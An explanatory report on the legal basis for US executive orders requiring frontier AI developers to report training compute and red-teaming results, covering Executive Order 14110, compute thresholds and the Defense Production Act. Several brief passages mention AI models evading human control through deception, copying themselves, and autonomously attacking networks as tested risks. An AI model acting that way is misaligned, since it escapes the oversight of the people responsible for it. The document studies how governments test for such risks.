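# Executive orders and agency mandates for reporting and safety testing of frontier AI

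## What the executive branch can require without a new law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. Since 2023, presidents, ministers and agencies in several countries have used orders, letters and agreements, rather than new laws, to try to learn what these models can do and to test them before release. US policy has changed the most. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed one inviting developers to submit models for voluntary testing.

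Executive action is faster than legislation, which can take years for AI. But an American President cannot order a private company to do something without legal authority. Whether the executive branch can impose a requirement depends on which existing law it can cite and how demanding the requirement is.

### What developers know and governments do not

Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer cannot effectively undo a theft of the weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty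 applies.

Red-teaming is testing in which experts try to make a model do harmful things, such as break into a computer network. The experts are usually the developer's employees or contractors, and the developer decides who sees the results.

An outsider who buys access to a finished product and probes it cannot learn how much compute went into the model, how well the company guards the weights, or what the red team got the model to do before the company added safeguards. This gap became hard to ignore in spring 2026, when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Governments mainly want earlier notice of such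 abilities. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that developers now understand them weeks or months before the hospitals, utilities and local governments that must defend themselves can prepare.

### Where an order gets its force

Congress makes federal law and the President carries it out. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that no statute defines these orders or grants a general power to issue them, although the power is generally accepted. In one of the earliest, George Washington asked the heads of departments for a clear account of their affairs. This was a kind of reporting duty, and it raised no difficulty because the department heads worked for him.

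An executive order binds private companies only if its authority comes from the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated. A later President can revoke the order, and Congress can cancel its effect if the power came from Congress. If an order's legal authority is doubtful, Congress can supply that authority by approving the order afterwards.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued the Secretary. Truman's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the seizure. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizure under certain conditions, but the government had not met those conditions and called one procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.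 The Court struck down the order by six votes to three, holding that only Congress could authorise the seizure.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which courts now rely on more than the main one. He sorted presidential actions into three groups according to Congress's position on them. Where Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, presidential power is at its greatest and a legal challenge is hard to win. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in what he called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on events. Where the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the President wins only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Truman had bypassed other procedures that Congress had set.

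One passage of Jackson's opinion bears directly on AI, since the US orders on frontier models rely on national security. He would give the President the widest latitude in commanding the armed forces against outside threats, but not in a domestic economic dispute, even though American troops in Korea needed the steel.

Presidents usually cite some statute when they defend an order in court, so the dispute is usually over how much power the statute gives them. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. That law lets a President "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Six justices held that the word does not include a power to tax imports. Three of the six also relied on a stricter rule, under which a President who claims a power of great consequence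 must show clear authorisation from Congress. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Court has used the stricter rule before, but the case leaves some doubt about how often it will apply. A President who used a loosely worded law to require AI testing would have to defend the requirement under both approaches.

### Five instruments

After the president issues an executive order, an agency normally has to use one of several other instruments to apply it to a company. These instruments differ a good deal in speed and in how much the public gets to see.

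The most conventional way for the executive branch to impose a requirement without a new law is an agency rule. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. The agency needs a statute that lets it make rules on the subject, and the process usually takes months at least. Courts can set the rule aside if it conflicts with the statute.

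An order to a single company is much faster than a public rule, but it skips the public argument beforehand. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by a legal research institute, gives the example of a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send certain chips to China and Russia. The requirement took effect at once. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has a similar but milder power. It can order companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study without alleging that they did anything wrong. Congress granted both powers.

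In a voluntary agreement, a company promises something that no law requires. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump's order the following month, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a broader voluntary framework.

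How voluntary this is in practice is disputed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but would know that legal and financial trouble might follow. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, citing the administration's use of export controls in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models out of public access. That claim is more about pressure than legal duty, but a company deciding whether to volunteer will surely consider what else the government could do to it.

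Finally, the government can set conditions in its contracts with AI companies. A statute on federal purchasing lets the President set policy for government contracts, and courts generally require only a "reasonably close nexus" between the condition and the statute's aim of economical and efficient buying. LawAI thought an order putting safety conditions into all federal AI contracts would probably survive that test. Conditions on grants are harder to justify because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress. Richards describes how a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's attempt to withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement.

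The executive branch already sets conditions on the AI it buys. The White House budget office told agencies in a memo to require documents from AI vendors on training, risk measures and test scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until March 2026 to adjust their policies. The memo does not ban any model and exempts national security systems, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. LawAI suggested a stricter clause that would forbid contractors to publish a sufficiently advanced model until someone had reviewed it, which would amount to a licensing requirement for every company that takes federal money. A developer could avoid this by giving up government business, and some might.

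### Four demands

The instrument is half of the matter. The other half is what the government wants from the company, and here the demands form a scale:

1. **Report facts.** The developer tells the government that it is training a model, how much compute it is using, who holds the weights and how it protects them.
2. **Hand over test results.** The developer discloses what its own red-teaming and other tests found.
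3. **Give access for testing.** Government experts examine the model themselves, before release if the access is to be of much use.
4. **Obtain permission.** The developer may not release or export the model until the government agrees.

A reporting mandate legally requires a company to meet either of the first two demands. A testing mandate requires it to let the government test a model, or to run tests itself that it might otherwise have skipped. A licensing requirement obliges it to obtain permission.

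Each step up places a heavier burden on the company. Reporting compute is paperwork. Test results may show how to misuse the product. Giving the government access to the model can lead to questions about its design and training data. It also puts sensitive material on government systems that hostile states would like to break into, a risk that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised about the June 2026 order. Requiring permission to release the model gives the government control of the release date.

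The executive branch's legal authority is weaker for inspecting models than for collecting information, and weaker still for requiring licences. Congress has given several agencies power to collect information from industry, but it has passed nothing that plainly lets an agency demand a working AI model for inspection. LawAI's short answer was that the executive branch could not build a comprehensive licensing system from existing powers. Export controls are an important exception, since they can require licences for some transfers.

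Requiring permission to publish also raises a First Amendment problem, because the amendment's protection of free speech is especially strong against rules that forbid publication in advance. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on this ground. LawAI considered model weights easier to restrict than ordinary code, since weights tell a computer what to do and humans can't read them, but whether the First Amendment allows such restrictions is unsettled.

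A voluntary order can include a heavier demand than a compulsory one. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners, which is the third demand on the scale. The 2023 order's demands were lighter, but developers had to comply with them.

### An order with no statute behind it

Suppose a President orders every developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities before release, citing "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no particular statute. Trump's June 2026 order opens with nearly the same words, but they caused no problem there because that order compels agencies and leaves companies free to decline.

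When the order takes effect, it binds the officials it names. For example, the Secretary of Commerce may have to set up a programme and write to the developers. The developers have no new legal duty, whatever the order's wording. A company that ignores the order faces no fine, because a fine requires a law. Justice William Douglas wrote in Youngstown that deciding sanctions should apply is a legislative act.

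If the Secretary sends letters demanding tests by a certain date, a developer can comply, refuse and wait to see what happens, or comply under protest while suing, as the steel companies did. It would sue the Secretary. Richards explains that the main statute on challenges to agency action does not apply directly to the President, but courts can forbid officials to enforce an unlawful order.

The developer must also show that the order harms it, which should be easy if testing costs money or delays a release. The developer doesn't have to be large, since small businesses and a group of 12 states brought the tariff cases. A customer waiting for a delayed model would have a weaker claim, and a citizen who only disapproves of the policy would have none.

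Quite possibly, nobody would sue over an order of doubtful legality. Republican politicians and industry groups questioned the legality of Biden's 2023 order, but LawAI knew of no lawsuit by mid-2024. Big developers want government contracts and good relations with the agencies that oversee them, so a legally doubtful order can last a long time if they would rather comply than sue.

If someone does sue, the court will look for a statute that authorizes the order, and the government's lawyers may cite one that the order left out. Ball and Frazier examined three candidates, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and found no clear authority in any of them for compulsory vetting of models. If the court agrees, the government will have to rely on the president's constitutional powers, and Jackson's view of the commander in chief's domestic role is a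 serious obstacle to that.

The government's best remaining argument is that Congress has been silent, which would put the order in the twilight zone. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described bills to require testing as proposals. The developer would reply that Congress has considered the idea and declined to act. The Youngstown majority counted Congress's 1947 rejection of a seizure amendment against Truman, but a bill that never reaches a vote is weaker evidence than a rejected one.

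In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders reserving public land because Congress had let at least 252 similar orders stand. But those orders concerned the government's own land, and Presidents have no comparable practice of telling software companies to test their products, so the courts would probably strike down the order.

The ruling might not come soon. The steel case took eight weeks from Truman's order to the final judgment, and the tariff cases took about a year, long enough for a leading developer to release several models.

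If an executive order cites a statute that allows the government to collect information from industry, a requirement to report facts has a decent chance of surviving in court, as does a requirement to share results from tests the company has already run. An order to run new tests is more doubtful, and citing the statute would not strengthen a ban on release without permission. Biden took roughly this approach in October 2023, citing the Defense Production Act.

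## The 2023 US order and its duty to report

On 21 July 2023, before President Biden imposed any reporting requirements on AI developers, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed at its request to follow eight rules on AI safety. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the rules as non-binding. The companies would have both their own staff and outsiders test the security of their systems before release. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), reported that this testing, done partly by independent experts, would cover major risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

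In September, the White House announced a second group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. They made the same promise on testing. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, to help outsiders report security flaws, and to publish what their systems could do and where people should not use them.

The companies did not commit to a minimum amount of testing or to any test result that would stop a release. The Associated Press noted that nobody had spelled out who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. James Steyer, founder of the non-profit Common Sense Media, said many tech companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges. Some smaller competitors worried that the regulation under discussion would benefit OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because they could afford to comply with it.

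A company that broke the commitments risked bad publicity but faced no penalty. The White House called them "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way.

### What Biden wanted from the order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it has little to do with frontier models. It gave federal agencies eight principles to follow, covering matters such as jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The first, on safety and security, called for standardised evaluations of AI systems, and for ways to understand and reduce their risks "before they are put to use".

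The duty to report is in section 4.2, and its stated aim is narrower. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, to impose it "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The wording is slightly odd for a safety measure. Biden presented AI as a supply that the country must be able to count on, like steel or ammunition, because he was relying on the Defense Production Act.

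Raimondo had 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring the reports.

### What developers had to report

The first part of section 4.2 covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), and had at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and a wide range of uses. It also had to show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", economic security or public health, or be easy to modify to reach that level.

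Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or concealment

Safeguards did not take a model out of the category. A model able to explain how to make a nerve agent still qualified even if the chatbot built on it refused to do so. This seems right for a security rule, since a thief who copies the weights can bypass the chatbot's safeguards and use the underlying ability.

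A developer had to report its current and planned training activities and the physical and digital security that protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how the company protected them. The owner and the holder can be different companies, such as when a developer stores its weights with a cloud provider. Developers had to report all of this on an ongoing basis.

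Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Once NIST had finished, developers would have to report how their models performed in relevant tests based on that guidance. They would also have to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests exposed.

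Until then, they had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: whether the model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; whether it could find software flaws and write code to exploit them; whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and whether it could copy or spread itself.

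A company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. The later requirement, for tests based on NIST's guidance, could be read as implying a duty to run those tests, but the order did not explicitly require them. The voluntary commitments partly filled this gap, because the leading developers had already promised to test, though not to give the government their results. The order made those results reportable.

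### Reporting a bad result

Section 4.2 required disclosure, but it did not require developers to pass a test before releasing a model. If a red team found that a new model could guide an amateur through most of the steps to making a dangerous virus, the developer had to tell the government and describe any measures it had taken in response. The section set no pass mark or waiting period and gave Raimondo no power to block a release, so the developer could release the model the next day without violating it.

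The order also gave government experts no right to examine the model. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI systems could produce nuclear, chemical, biological or other threats, and told NIST to help make test environments available. These instructions applied only to agencies, so a developer could keep its model on its own computers. On the scale of demands from reporting facts to obtaining permission, the order stopped at the second step.

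The duty to report is weaker than it might sound, but a warning is still useful. An official who learns that a model can break into hospital networks can warn the hospitals, ask the company to delay release, or look for another law that would require a delay.

### Owners of large computers, and their foreign customers

Biden's order also covered computing clusters, which are groups of machines linked closely enough to work on one job. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report it, along with its location and total computing power, even if no one was using it to train a frontier model.

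Another part of section 4.2, with a different legal basis, covered cloud providers, which rent out computing power. For that part, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law at issue in the later tariff cases, and on a 2015 emergency declaration over malicious cyber activity.

President Biden told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. The provider would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run, but the customer would not have to report anything to the US government.

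Some foreign customers rent from resellers abroad, so the regulations were to cover resellers too. US providers would have to bar foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers reported such training runs, and would pass the reports on to the Commerce Department. Raimondo also had 180 days to propose rules for checking the identity of resellers' foreign customers. The records would include customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses they logged in from. She could exempt particular providers, resellers or types of account from these checks.

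The cloud rules were set to take longer than the rest of section 4.2, because Biden told Raimondo to *require* reports from developers and cluster owners but only to *propose* regulations for cloud providers.

### The interim thresholds

A developer planning a model can't know for certain whether it will be good at designing weapons. Biden therefore told Raimondo to replace the broad definition with technical conditions that a company could check, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she did, these numbers applied:

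| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training | The developer |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed it |
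| A foreign customer's model | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster that also met the threshold above | The US cloud provider, once regulations were final |

For the time being, the compute threshold mattered more than the definition. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations was below the threshold and one trained with 10²⁷ was above it, regardless of how good either was at cyberattacks.

A model trained mostly on DNA sequences might meet the biological threshold without meeting the definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it may not have tens of billions of parameters or a wide range of uses. Biden did not explain in the order why this threshold was lower. Presumably his advisers thought a specialised model could become dangerous with far less training.

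### What 10²⁶ operations means

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. This gives a simple estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

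Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, in which case the formula counts only the active ones.

Anthropic does not publish these figures for its Claude models, so an outsider has to guess. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov gave two sets of guesses for the Claude Opus 4 series. Putting them into the formula gives:

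| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | about 3.0 × 10²⁶ | about 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The earlier guess puts Opus at three times the threshold, and the revised one puts it below. Nesov revised the guess after Anthropic had disclosed new information about its training compute, so the lower figure is not independent evidence. But the change shows why a government might want reports from developers. A well-informed outsider placed the same models first above the threshold and then below it, while Anthropic could look up the answer.

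The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can also take a lot of compute. Biden's threshold referred to the computing power used to train a model, so reinforcement learning presumably counted too. Section 4.2 did not settle whether a developer who trained an old model further should include the compute from the original run, which might push the total over the threshold.

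The time a cluster needs to reach the threshold depends on its speed and on how much of that speed it really delivers:

**time = total operations ÷ (maximum speed × utilisation)**

A cluster exactly at the threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, so it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters are slower because chips break down or sit idle waiting for data or for other chips. At 40% utilisation, which is realistic for a large training run, the job takes 29 days. At 30% it takes 39 days. The cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation.

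The order's thresholds were high for 2023 and were apparently meant for the next generation of models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its best model when Biden signed the order, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates each A100 at about 312 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the cluster would have had about 8% of the threshold speed for clusters. If it ran at a third of its maximum speed, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold for models.

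The order also had some gaps in how it counted operations. Chips can do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and an 8-bit operation is commonly about twice as fast as a 16-bit one. The threshold treated all operations alike and did not specify a precision for measuring a cluster's maximum speed, so the same cluster could have been above the threshold when measured at 8-bit precision and below it at 16-bit.

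The interim threshold for foreign customers was easier to avoid because it applied only when both the training run and the cluster were large. A foreign company could have rented a cluster half the size and trained for about 58 days instead of 29. An American developer that did the same would still have had to report the model, because the 10²⁶ threshold for developers applied regardless of cluster size.

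### Is compute a good trigger?

Biden wanted developers to report training runs while they were still being planned. Compute is a good measure for this because a developer that has set aside chips for a run knows roughly how many operations they will perform.

Compute is also easy to measure, because the number of chips and the hours they ran should be in the company's own records. Officials could have used the cluster reports as a rough check on developers' claims about their training runs. A developer whose only cluster was exactly at the threshold could finish about one 10²⁶-operation run a month, so a claim to have done five in a month or to have left the cluster idle all year would look strange. Finally, a high threshold spares most small developers the paperwork, since they can't afford such large runs.

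All this is useful only if compute indicates what a model can do. In 2023 there was good reason to think so. According to Transformer, each major model used far more compute than the one before, and the gains were so consistent that people called them scaling laws. Successive GPT models had grown by roughly a factor of 100.

GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for it than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A pretraining compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

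The evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold in particular became much stronger in December 2026, when it came from a developer rather than from outside estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released that year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that some of these models had set new performance benchmarks. The figure counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN, who also quoted Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less".

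So if Biden's interim threshold had still been in force in 2026, Anthropic could have released several of the world's most capable models without crossing it.

The threshold might still have applied to the largest models. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only *most* of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train it. If that is even roughly right, the threshold would have applied to Mythos, whose hacking skills caused alarm in spring 2026, and the models it missed would have been slightly less capable ones trained with less compute.

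But models trained with less compute catch up. Nesov thinks new training methods from 2026 get about three times as much from each operation. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as he supposes, a developer using the new methods could match it with about 10²⁶, at the threshold. Another such improvement would put an equally capable model well below it. The exact figures are guesses, but any fixed threshold will have this problem as long as training methods improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a similar point that a staff member at the AI evaluator METR made in a personal capacity. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

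One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, one of the later state measures to use that number. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large AI developers.

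David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that this is about one hundredth of the compute of leading frontier models. In 2023, smaller competitors had raised the same fear about regulation.

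Sacks has a point about the burden. A cluster at Biden's threshold could do 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and GPT-4 probably passed that number before the order existed. But his comparison with the leading models looks weaker after Kaplan's disclosure four days later. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, then 10²⁵ is not so far below the frontier. Limiting the duty to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would also remove some of the burden. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a company of Anthropic's size can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

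Another response is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Unlike compute, this measure would reflect improvements in pretraining methods. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is a big omission. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, according to Kaplan's figures, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it and on how a company divides that text into tokens, so regulators would struggle to compare two companies.

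Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This would probably give a much better picture of the risk, but it would cost more, and the government could not use tests of a finished model to learn about a training run that is still being planned. Compute remains hard to replace as an early trigger for reporting, so it would make sense to keep it and add a capability test for models below the compute threshold.

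A crude trigger is also easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a licence, because the developer of a harmless model that gets caught only has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error under Biden's order, since the government then gets no warning, which is a reason to set the threshold too low rather than too high.

Biden told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to update the technical conditions regularly, so she could have lowered the threshold or added other criteria without a new executive order. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

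## Whether the Defense Production Act could support the reporting duty

Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) in section 4.2 of his order without saying which part he was relying on. The Act contains several different powers, some far more forceful than a duty to report. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so the government could get private industry to produce what the military needed. By 2023, Congress had renewed the Act 53 times and let four of its seven original titles lapse, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

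Title I requires suppliers to fill an agency's priority orders before their other orders. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which in the Korean War meant rationing metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Title III provides money, mostly as subsidies and purchases. In April 2020, the Defense Department used it to spend $133 million on face mask production. Title VII contains other powers, including the power to gather information under section 705.

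LawAI concluded that Biden relied mainly on section 705. His demand for "information, reports, or records" closely follows the section's wording, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that she was using the Act "to do a survey" of companies that train large language models. The Congressional Research Service also thought the most likely basis was Title VII, which contains section 705.

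### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President "obtain such information from, require such reports and the keeping of such records by" any person. The President can also inspect a person's premises or property and take sworn testimony. The President may use these powers as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes getting information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence.

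The power comes with two conditions. Before officials use it, someone with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Biden would have had little trouble meeting the second condition, since no agency was collecting this information about frontier models.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a leading AI developer, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

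If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it tells them unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report.

This protects developers from leaks but not from hackers. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, raised the problem in March 2024 at a hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and quoted a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list". Asked whether the Commerce Department could keep the data from China, two of the four witnesses said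 no and one said yes.

BIS, the export-control agency, has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. It studied the American AI sector in 1994 and the supply chain of the C-17 military transport aircraft in 2018, and finished a study of the information and communications industry's supply chains in 2022. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced another survey, of about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

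### The argument for the duty

The case for using section 705 on frontier AI has four steps:

1. Congress has defined "national defense" broadly, and the definition covers the protection of critical infrastructure.
2. The President may collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence in this sense.
3. Companies that develop frontier models or own very large computing clusters are part of that industry.
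4. Continuing reports on training, security and red-teaming are a way of carrying out such a study.

If all four hold, Biden was using a power Congress had given him, which is the strongest position a President can have under Justice Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*.

The Act's definition of "national defense" is clearly broad. In 1950 it covered only military and atomic energy operations. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, the fullest published case against Biden's use of the Act, recounts that Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. Critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

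Presidents of both parties have taken advantage of this. Trump used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it to speed up baby formula production. Mehra thinks both went too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. That may well be a reason for Congress to rewrite the definition, but courts have to apply the one in the statute until Congress does so.

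Frontier AI also fits fairly easily within the industrial base. LawAI notes that the government had already listed next-generation AI and safe or secure AI as critical and emerging technologies in 2022. The requirement to report large computing clusters is the easiest part of Biden's reporting duty to defend, because industrial surveys are meant to find out who owns strategically important machines, how many they have, and where they keep them.

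### "There's not a national emergency"

The most common political objection was that Biden had used an emergency law when there was no emergency. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who was working with the Democratic majority leader on AI legislation, as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. He added that the Act was not made for this. Mace called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She said that if AI was an emergency, it wasn't a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end.

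Section 705 lets the President collect information without a declaration of war or emergency, as LawAI pointed out, as long as there is a need connected with the Act. Congress refers in the Act's general provisions to meeting defence requirements in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

Mehra makes a better argument. She accepts that the Act covers some future threats, but says they must be specific and clearly connected to defence. Biden, she argues, was worried about problems such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. But the passages she quotes to show this come from the opening sections of the order, which set out policy for the whole government. In section 4.2, Biden gave national defence and critical infrastructure as the reasons for the reports, and the red-team results he wanted straight away concerned dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

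She also called these dangers speculative. That was arguable in January 2025, but it would be hard to defend in court after the British tests of Mythos in spring 2026.

### Safety results and production capacity

Twenty state attorneys general, including Sean Reyes of Utah, objected to the order in February 2024. According to Fox News, their main argument about the Act was that Congress had authorized the President to encourage production, not to regulate how a technology develops. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mace's subcommittee that Biden had turned the Act "on its head". Industry lobbyists also opposed the duty.

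Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, argued that the supply of AI was not under threat. The United States led the world in AI, he said, and the White House seemed, if anything, to fear an oversupply. He added that even in a shortage, reports would not have produced more AI.

This would be a good objection to a subsidy, because before spending money under Title III, the President must determine, among other things, that the product is essential to national defence and that the money is the best way to make up a shortfall. Section 705 doesn't require these determinations, and it would be odd if it did, since officials may need a study to find out whether there is a shortfall.

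LawAI also replies that safety testing is as much a part of advanced manufacturing as machining the parts. BIS devoted more than ten pages of its C-17 survey to what suppliers were paying for physical and computer security. This is a close precedent for asking an AI developer how it protects its model weights. If a foreign government can steal the weights, the industry is a less reliable supplier to the military.

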